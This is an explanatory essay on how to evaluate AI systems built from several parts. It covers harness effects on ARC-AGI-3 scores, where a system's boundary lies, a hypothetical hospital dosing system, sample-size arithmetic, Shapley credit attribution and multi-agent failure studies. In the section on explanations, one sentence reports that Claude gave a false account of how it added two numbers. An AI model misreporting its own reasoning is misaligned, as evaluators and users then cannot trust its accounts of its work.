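The organisation ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and the score depends on how many moves they need compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results from September 2026 for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which offers every company's models the same minimal interface, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, its private reasoning also stayed available between requests,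 and the software compacted long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

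The figures that most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results for each harness and come from different effort settings. At the same effort setting, the two harnesses' scores still differed by at least 35.9 points. Changing the effort setting within the Provider Adapter harness changed the score by at most 3.2 points. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

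OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why memory matters so much in these games, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

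The 99.9% score applies to Astra together with OpenAI's memory management. It is the better guide for someone using Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because OpenAI says it uses both memory settings there. A developer whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect results closer to the Standard score. The Standard score is also the right one for comparing different companies' models, since every model gets the same interface.

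Neither figure is a score for Astra alone, because a model can't play a game until some software shows it the screen and passes on its moves. The extra points shouldn't be credited to the adapter either, because a harness scores nothing without a model. According to ARC Prize, the adapter contains no information about the games. It preserves what the model has worked out, so any grasp the system has of the rules must come from the model's reasoning. That wouldn't follow if the harness contained a solution to each game.

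One could argue that the Standard harness hides what Astra can do, since the human players could remember their own reasoning between moves. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. These positions are compatible, since Astra may be able to work out the rules of nearly every game and still be poor at choosing which discoveries to record. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the harness would then affect the *hold* of its understanding more than the *depth*, although the scores alone can't establish this.

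Leaving out the harness has already misled people. According to TNW, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a large improvement. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize credits "Astra" with surpassing human efficiency on 96% of levels, a figure ARC Prize measured with the Provider Adapter.

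In a further test, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The system's boundary is hard to draw in advance because the tools didn't exist when the game began. On Zhang and colleagues' account, they are catalysts that the model made for itself. If the tools count as part of the system, the system learned something about the maze even though the model's weights didn't change.

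ARC Prize released its annual results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter. The earlier Astra had already scored 99.9% that way, so the new score is almost no evidence of improvement. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning entries can run offline. The boundary of such an entry is easy to draw because everything it needs is in the package.

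### Four criteria for drawing the boundary

The *stable prediction* criterion counts as part of the system whatever we need to know about to keep predicting correctly as circumstances change. Astra's harness is therefore part of the system, since predictions that ignore it could be off by 80 points. Gravity is excluded because it is the same in every case we want to predict. This criterion fits the whole-system view best, but it makes the boundary depend on which changes we expect.

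*Causal integration* groups parts that affect one another much more than they affect anything else. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread on this basis, and the criterion also suits the organisation view. But the connections inside a language model are so much denser than the text passing between models that, if density is the test, hardly any composite will count as one system. A sparse connection can still matter a great deal, as when the kidney warning reaches the language model in a single sentence.

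Another option is to include what persists over time. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, distinguish an agent's continuity within a single run from its persistence across runs. They argue that agents built on language models have difficulty maintaining either, because the model retains nothing between calls and small changes in wording can alter its behaviour. Adding a memory store helps, but makes agents harder to count. If two agents share a model and part of a memory store, Perrier and Bennett think it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system.

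Finally, the boundary could depend on who deploys the system, so that the system includes everything an organisation puts into service and is responsible for. This is often the easiest criterion to apply, and it suits questions of responsibility. But a new contract could move the boundary without changing what the system does.

These criteria can give different results for a single conversation. Suppose a hospital runs the medicine system's search model and library on its own server, along with a file of notes about each patient, and rents the language model from a company. A nurse asks about a child's dose. Just before the language model would have asked for the child's weight, the company replaces it with a newer model. The new model reads the transcript and the notes, and recommends a dose without asking for the weight.

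If persistence is the criterion for what counts as one system, a single system was present throughout and forgot to ask, because the conversation, the notes and the library all continued. If the criterion is causal integration, one system ended and another began when the new model replaced the old one. The intention to ask was lost with the old model's stored results, and the new model never had it. The library probably belongs to neither system, because it exchanges only text with either model.

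We need to know more about the new model before we can apply stable prediction. If the new model nearly always asks for a missing weight, as the old one did, the nurse can go on expecting "the system" to ask and treat this case as a lapse. If it seldom asks, she needs to treat the system as a different one from the change onward. Deployment gives two answers. The hospital's system includes everything it put on the ward, including the rented model, while the company's system is the language model, with the hospital's leaflets as part of a customer's input.

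The right boundary depends on what someone wants to claim. We need causal integration to say that a system *intended* to ask for the weight, since only the old model had that intention. Deciding who should be held responsible for a wrong dose requires knowing who deployed what. The claim that a system understands dosage is useful mainly because people rely on that claim when they meet new patients, so stable prediction should be the main criterion for it, applied to the system they will actually use.

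That system may include a person. Suppose the medicine system gets 90 out of 100 doses right and a pharmacist corrects the other ten before they reach a patient. The perfect record belongs to the models and the pharmacist together. If the hospital took that record as proof that the models understand dosage and moved the pharmacist to another ward, it would make the same mistake as an employer who saw Bob's driving record and gave him the old van.

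## How the choice changes the design of an evaluation

Suppose the hospital is thinking of letting the medicine system recommend doses without a pharmacist's check, and asks three evaluators whether the system understands dosage. An evaluator who holds the whole-system view would predict what the system will recommend for new patients and count how often she is right. One who holds the component-score view would test the search model and the language model separately and calculate a score for the pair. One who holds the organisation view would alter what passes between the models and see how the dose changes. The three evaluators could reach different verdicts, so the hospital should decide what it wants to claim before paying for any tests.

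### Predictions recorded in advance

Because right answers alone aren't enough for the whole-system view, the evaluator has to write down what she predicts the system will do in each case before running it, so that she can't revise the attribution to fit the results. The cases must also be held out, meaning nobody used them to build the system or form the predictions. Published leaflets are risky because the language model may have learned them in training. Leaflets for invented drugs, with the same kinds of rules as real leaflets, avoid this problem.

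She also needs rival predictors. In a hypothetical set of 200 held-out cases, 140 patients need the usual dose and 60 need half. For 20 of those 60, the software has separated the kidney warning from the dose. The system gives the usual dose to all 140 patients who need it. It halves the dose in all 40 cases where the warning is still with the dose, and in 5 of the other 20, where the search model happened to return both.

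| Description of the system | Correct predictions in all 200 cases | Correct predictions for the 60 who need half |
|---|---|---|
| It understands dosing and wants to give a safe dose | 185 | 45 |
| It copies the usual dose from the leaflet | 155 | 15 |
| It halves the dose unless the software has separated the warning | 195 | 55 |

The copying description looks quite good on the 140 easy patients, but all three descriptions predict the same dose for them. Only cases where the descriptions predict different doses can show which is better, so the evaluator should include plenty of those. Attributing understanding to the system predicts its doses far better than the copying rule does, but a little worse than the engineer's description. It would help the nurse to think of the system as understanding dosing, as long as someone also tells her about the divided leaflets.

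If the system sometimes answers the same question differently, each predictor should give a probability. A common penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the system halved the dose and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the system halves the dose and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 every time, so a predictor who does no better than that has learned nothing useful about the system.

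### Leyton-Brown and Shoham's black-box test

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) proposes a test that uses only a system's answers. The test measures whether the answers are good, while Dennett's approach measures whether they are predictable. A system that made the same mistake every time would be easy to predict but would fail the test.

The test begins with a *scope*, which is a set of questions and a rule for how often each kind comes up. Natural rephrasings of a question belong to the scope too. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". "I don't know" can earn a high or a low score, depending on the question. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

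average score ≥ passing grade

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ a very low limit

For the medicine system, a tenfold overdose would count as ridiculous, while "ask a pharmacist" might score 0.5. A system that referred every patient to a pharmacist would never give a ridiculous answer, but its average score of 0.5 would be below a passing grade of 0.7.

One way to set the limit is to choose how long the system should run without a ridiculous answer. Suppose the hospital wants a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions safely. If *r* is the limit, then

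(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, so *r* ≈ 0.000513,

or about one answer in 2,000. The evaluator now asks *n* questions drawn at random and sees no ridiculous answers. If the true rate were as high as *r*, she would have had a probability of (1 − *r*)ⁿ of seeing none. To bring that probability down to 5%, she needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 5,840.

Therefore, 1,000 questions are too few, even if the system answers all of them correctly. Mistakes make the requirement much harder to meet. According to Leyton-Brown and Shoham, a system that gives three ridiculous answers can't pass a test of 10,000 questions but can pass one of 100,000.

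An average score takes far fewer questions to establish. If a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, we can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. An exam of ordinary length can therefore show that a system is generally competent, but not that its dangerous mistakes are rare enough. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that checking an answer by hand costs between $5 and $50. Checking 10,000 answers at $10 each would cost $100,000, and the hospital would have to pay again whenever it replaced one of the models.

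Explanations can reduce the number of questions if they describe a definite procedure that applies to many cases. If the evaluator has checked a procedure that covers half the scope, showing that the system stays within the limit on ridiculous answers takes about half as many questions, all drawn from the other half. This assumes that the system uses the procedure every time. An evaluator has reason not to rely on a language model's own explanation for this, because Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. In a composite system, engineers can instead move a calculation such as halving a dose into ordinary code and inspect the code.

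The guarantee holds only for questions drawn from the scope. A table of 200,000 rows covering every drug the hospital stocks would pass the test, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham would accept that result because they think looking inside a system adds no evidence beyond its answers. A hospital that will never stock another drug might accept it too. But if a hospital buys new drugs every month, the test would show how the system handles them only if the questions came from leaflets the system had never processed.

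### Testing each part on the inputs it receives

On the component-score view, the evaluator has to choose what input to test each component on. If the search model and the language model each score 0.90 and their errors are independent, the product rule predicts 81 correct answers out of 100. But the language model was tested on complete passages that evaluators supplied. In use, it receives five chunks of text at a time, some about other groups of patients and some cut off mid-sentence. Suppose evaluators instead give it the passages that the search model returned for the 90 questions on which the search succeeded, and it answers only 72 correctly, or 80%. The better forecast for the pair is then 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

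This calculation no longer depends on the errors being independent, because 80% is the language model's success rate on questions where the search succeeded. But to measure that rate, the evaluator has to run the whole system on those questions, so to make a real forecast she has to apply the two rates to fresh questions, or to a new system that reuses one of the parts. She should also choose the combining rule beforehand, because two scores of 0.90 are compatible with any result from 0.80 to 0.90, and someone who picks the rule afterwards can make almost any of those results look like a successful forecast.

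Evaluators of retrieval systems commonly score the search and the answer separately. They score the search on *recall*, the proportion of the relevant passages that it returns, and *precision*, the proportion of the returned passages that are relevant. They check whether the returned passages support the answer (often called *faithfulness*) and whether the answer is correct.

These scores can differ sharply. Suppose a question requires two passages, one giving the usual dose and one giving the kidney warning, and the search returns five passages that include only the first. Recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.2. The language model recommends 200 mg, which the passage fully supports, so a hospital that measured only faithfulness would give this wrong answer full marks.

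An evaluator can help explain such errors by running the same end-to-end test questions with no passages, with the passages the search model returns, and with passages a pharmacist has picked by hand. Suppose the scores for invented drugs are 0, 72 and 90 out of 100. The system would then get 18 more answers right if its search were as good as the pharmacist's. If the scores for common drugs are 60, 80 and 92, the language model can already give most of the doses without passages.

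### Ablations, substitutions and internal evidence

The organisation view requires the evaluator to interfere with the process. The simplest way is ablation, which means switching off one component. If she switches off the search model, the score on invented drugs should fall sharply, but the score on common drugs may not, because the system can still answer from memorised doses.

Substitution, which replaces something instead of removing it, can be more precise. Suppose a patient's kidneys filter 35 ml a minute and a leaflet halves the dose below 30, so the right recommendation is the usual dose. If the evaluator changes the threshold to 40 before the passage reaches the language model, the system should halve the dose. If it still recommends the usual dose, the leaflet isn't controlling the answer. The evaluator should also make edits that ought to have no effect, such as changing the manufacturer's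 name.

To evaluate what happens inside a model, the evaluator needs evidence about its intermediate steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation of a neural network *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer.

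Two explanations of the medicine system illustrate the difference. In the first, the language model compares the patient's filtration rate with the threshold and then halves the dose. In the second, it recalls a stored dose for that drug and range of rates. Both might predict all of the model's answers about drugs it saw in training, but only the first implies that the model represents the result of a comparison before it gives a dose, and that changing this representation would change the dose. A researcher with access to the model's internals could test that, but a hospital that rents the model would have to rely on the messages between the models.

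### When the whole and its parts give different results

An evaluator who runs both end-to-end and component tests can get four combinations of results. In this table, the parts "fail" if at least one falls below its standard.

| Result | Whole-system view | Component-score view | Organisation view | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passes, parts pass | Attributes understanding if the attribution also beat simpler predictors | Attributes understanding if the rule forecast the result | Undecided, because memorised answers could explain it | Edit the passages and see whether the dose follows |
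| Whole passes, a part fails | Attributes understanding on the same condition | Withholds it, or accepts that the rule was wrong | Undecided, because other parts may make up for the weak one or may be doing all the work | Remove the weak part and test invented drugs |
| Whole fails, parts pass | Withholds it | Predicted success, so the rule was wrong | Withholds it from the whole and suspects the connections | Retest each part on the inputs it receives in use |
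| Whole fails, a part fails | Withholds it | Withholds it | Withholds it from the whole, though one part may work well | Replace each part in turn with a person's correct output |

The views differ most when every part passes its test but the whole system fails. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that accidents can arise from interactions among components that all work as designed, and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that interactions can introduce failures that no agent has alone, and can also make an agent's existing failures more or less common. A component test could therefore correctly identify the mistakes a part makes but misestimate how often it will make them in the system.

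In the bottom row, engineers can learn which repair would help by replacing the outputs of some parts with correct ones. If the system succeeds when a pharmacist picks the passages, they should improve the search. If it succeeds only when she both picks the passages and calculates the dose, improving one model alone won't be enough.

### How to share credit between two redundant parts

Ablation can mislead an evaluator about redundant parts. Suppose the medicine system has two search tools, one that matches keywords and another that compares vectors, and a language model that refuses to answer without a passage. The system scores 0.90 with both tools, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Removing one tool at a time does not change the score, so an evaluator who treated the change in score as the tool's contribution would conclude that both tools are worthless, even though the system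 needs at least one of them.

The Shapley value, from the mathematical theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which engineers could add the parts. Let *v*(*S*) be the system's score when it has only the set of parts *S*. For a system with *n* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

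where |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. Two tools can arrive in only two orders. The keyword tool adds 0.90 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is

½ × (0.90 − 0) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.45.

The vector tool also gets 0.45, and the two values add up to the system's score of 0.90.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same weakness in removing agents from a team one at a time. In one case, its reference method gave three roles credits of 3, 11 and 0, while one-at-a-time removal gave them 0, 8 and 0. When every agent has an exact copy, removal gives no agent any credit, because the copy does the missing agent's work.

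Shapley values hide something too, as three designs for the pair of search tools show.

| Design | Keyword tool alone | Vector tool alone | Both | Loss if either is removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool can do the whole job | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Each tool covers half the questions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One finds the leaflet and the other finds the passage in it | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

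The designs have identical Shapley values, but the hospital should treat them very differently. In the first design, it could switch off a tool to save money, whereas in the last, switching off a tool would disable the system. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, proves that a model can have a positive Shapley value even when other models can fully replace it. Shapley values are designed to divide rewards fairly rather than to identify redundant parts.

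To find a model's unique contribution, Lei You sends every model the same inputs and looks for the weighted mixture of the other models' outputs that comes closest to the target model's. The unique contribution is whatever the mixture can't reproduce, so a model that exactly duplicates another has none. No number of ordinary logs can establish this if the models handled different questions. For example, if a router sends all questions about children's doses to one model, the logs contain no record of what the other would have recommended.

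Shapley values can't replace a whole-system score because they come from dividing one. To calculate them, the evaluator must first score the complete system and every smaller combination of its parts, and the values add up to the complete system's score. If the test covered only common drugs, the values describe contributions to answering questions about common drugs. They also don't carry over to other systems. The keyword tool gets 0.45 in a system with the vector tool, but would get 0.90 in one without it.

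Shapley values are still useful for deciding what to improve. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies them to an agent's modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. An agent may not run without one of these modules, so the researchers start with a default version of each and replace the defaults with the versions they are testing, in every combination. They report that modules with high Shapley values reliably improve performance when combined.

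*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components that engineers add to a language model's instructions. It records 183 violations of the pattern in which a component helps less as others are added. Engineers who add whichever component helps most at each step can therefore miss the best combination. The interference between components also reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, so a hospital shouldn't assume that results from a small, cheap model will hold for a larger one.

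### What studies of failing multi-agent systems found

Researchers have also used observed failures to decide where to put checks. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, a 2025 classification used in several later studies, sorts 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three broad groups, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches these groups with three places to put checks: the instructions to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the standard for accepting the final output. Testing agents in isolation would miss many failures at the handoffs.

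Some failures are simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, analyzes AgentVerse, a system in which a model recruits a team by listing a set number of agents in a fixed format. When AgentVerse used a mid-sized model from Alibaba, formatting problems that prevented any final answer made up 53% of its errors on a general-knowledge benchmark and 57% on a mathematics benchmark. A component test that scored only the reasoning wouldn't have predicted these failures, so an evaluator should score each part's output in the exact form that the next part needs.

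Other failures look like successes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability although none of the later agents had checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The medicine system would fail similarly if its search returned an empty leaflet and the language model recommended a dose anyway. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, runs that go wrong often finish without an error signal. Counting crashes therefore underestimates the number of failures, and the evaluator has to check the answers.

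People reading logs can't always tell which agent caused a failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts read records of failed runs and named the agent mainly responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators worked independently. All three chose the same point of failure in 73.88% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.90%. *MAESTRO* used language models as judges and found that they could disagree about the cause even when they had identical information.

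Looking for a single faulty component may be part of the difficulty. If the software separates a warning from a dose and the language model fails to detect that the leaflet has no section on kidneys, correcting either fault would have prevented the error. An experiment is more informative than a vote among annotators. The evaluator reruns the case, say, ten times with the missing warning restored and ten times without it. The runs without it are needed because a system with some randomness may succeed on a second attempt without any repair. If the dose is right nine times with the warning and twice without it, the missing warning made a difference.

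An evaluator also has to decide how many failures to examine. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad and narrower categories but only 80.8% of the specific labels, while samples of 2,000 contained 99.2%. The labels that took longest to appear included misreading a tool's output and sharing information poorly. Misreading a leaflet is a mistake of this kind for the medicine system, so a hospital that found no misread leaflets in 50 failures would have little reason to think the system never misreads them.

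### An eight-agent pipeline with evidence for three agents

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes PAWNI, a pipeline of eight agents that interviews someone about a complex task and then writes a detailed prompt for a chatbot. The Scout agent searches the web for good practice, the Architect asks the questions, and the Judge uses four language models to score the drafts. The other five tidy the request, write drafts, turn criticism into instructions and format the result.

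Four people each worked on one task, such as planning a month in Europe or designing a clinical study, using a chatbot alone on one day and with PAWNI on another. Raters who didn't know which prompts came from PAWNI found 42.5% of a checklist's elements in the participants' own prompts and 91.3% in PAWNI's. Participants rated the chatbot's answers 6.5 out of 7 on average with PAWNI and 4.0 without it. Sankar and colleagues stress that four people are too few to estimate the size of any benefit. Everyone also used PAWNI second, after practising on the same task.

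These are end-to-end results. For evidence about the parts, the researchers used logs, which covered three of the eight agents. The Scout returned a similar number of findings for each of four unrelated subjects. The Architect asked between 30 and 46 questions, over more rounds when the initial request contained an impossible constraint. The Judge gave the first drafts an average of 3.97 out of 10 and the finished prompts 9.27, although one of the four final scores was missing. Sankar and colleagues add that such records describe what an agent did but not what difference it made.

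The paper takes the Judge's low marks for the first drafts as a sign that it doesn't simply approve the pipeline's own work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first draft is an ideal *answer* to the user's task, while the Judge's criteria are for a good *prompt*, with a role, instructions and an output format. An answer would usually lack these, so a judge that only checked for the right headings might have given much the same scores.

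Ablations could show what the agents contribute, and Sankar and colleagues list some for a later study. They would disable the Scout, use one judge instead of four, and replace the Architect with a fixed form of 18 questions. The fixed form is the most important test, because spending half an hour thinking about a task may help people no matter who writes the questions. Testing every combination of the eight agents would take 2⁸ = 256 versions, and many wouldn't run because the later agents need the earlier ones' output. Replacing each agent with a simple default would be more practical. Sankar and colleagues accept that, until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports claims about the pipeline but not about its agents.

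### A protocol for the medicine system

The hospital could begin its evaluation by defining the system under test. The system consists of the search model, the library, the code that divides the leaflets, and the language model with its instructions, all in the versions that the ward will use. It excludes the pharmacist because the hospital wants to know what happens without her. The evaluator also records how the software handles memory and long conversations, since such settings alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 35.9 points. The evaluation tests the claim that the system understands dosing for adults with reduced kidney function, for any drug that has a leaflet.

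The first set of held-out cases is 1,000 questions, drawn at random from those nurses have asked since the system was built. Pharmacists mark the answers. If the average mark is 0.9, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true average for such questions is at least 0.875. For the second set, a program generates 5,840 more questions by combining patients' details from the hospital's records with drugs from its stock, then flags every dose in the answers that exceeds a safe maximum. Automatic marking makes this number practical, but the result covers only the kinds of question the program can generate and the errors it can recognise.

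The remaining cases concern 50 invented drugs, with six questions about each:

- one about a patient just above the kidney threshold
- one about a patient just below it
- the second question again, with the patient's name and the order of the facts changed
- one that leaves out the filtration rate
- one for which two leaflets disagree
- one that asks the system to explain its dose and how the dose would change for a different patient

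Before anyone runs these 300 cases, four predictors submit forecasts in writing. The first assumes that the system knows the leaflets and wants to give a safe dose. The second assumes that it copies the usual dose, and the third that it makes mistakes at the same rate as in its last test, whatever the question. The fourth, an engineer, predicts from the design. All four have the same time for each case, and the evaluator compares their forecasts on the cases where they disagree.

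For the component tests, she checks whether the search returns every passage a question needs. She then tests the language model on those passages and again on passages a pharmacist has chosen. She measures both success rates on half of the invented drugs and records their product as a forecast for the other half. She also records how far off the forecast may be before she rejects the rule.

She then changes the system and runs each version ten times to allow for randomness. She switches off the search, restores warnings that the software has separated, changes the kidney threshold in the passage, and makes edits that shouldn't matter. If the company that supplies the language model allows it, researchers also look inside the model for a representation of the comparison between the patient's rate and the threshold, and test whether altering it changes the dose.

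| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The average on the ward's questions clears the pass mark | The system is competent at the questions this ward asks |
| No dangerous dose in 5,840 generated questions | Doses above the safe maximum are rarer than about 1 in 2,000 on questions like these |
| The attribution beats copying and the fixed error rate | Treating the system as understanding dosing helps people predict it |
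| The engineer's forecasts beat the attribution | Nurses should also learn the exceptions that the engineer relied on |
| The component forecast is close enough | The combining rule works for this design and can help in choosing replacement parts |
| Doses for invented drugs follow the relevant edits and ignore the others | The leaflets control the doses, and memorised doses don't explain the results |
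| The system also explains its doses and predicts correctly how they would change | The system understands dosing within the scope tested |
| Researchers find the comparison inside the model, and altering it changes the dose | The language model applies the threshold by a process that should carry over to new drugs |

Some combinations of test results would support only limited use of the system. If it passes every test except the one for dangerous doses, it may understand dosing about as well as a capable but careless pharmacist, and the hospital should keep the check. If it passes the dangerous-dose test but ignores edits to the leaflets, it may be safe for drugs already in stock, and the ward should send questions about new drugs to a pharmacist.

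When the supplier replaces the language model, the search model's measured recall is still valid, because the questions and the library haven't changed. Everything that depends on the language model needs testing again, including all 5,840 generated questions. The hospital could start with the 50 invented drugs, if it has kept their leaflets off the internet, and restore the pharmacist's check while it waits for the results.
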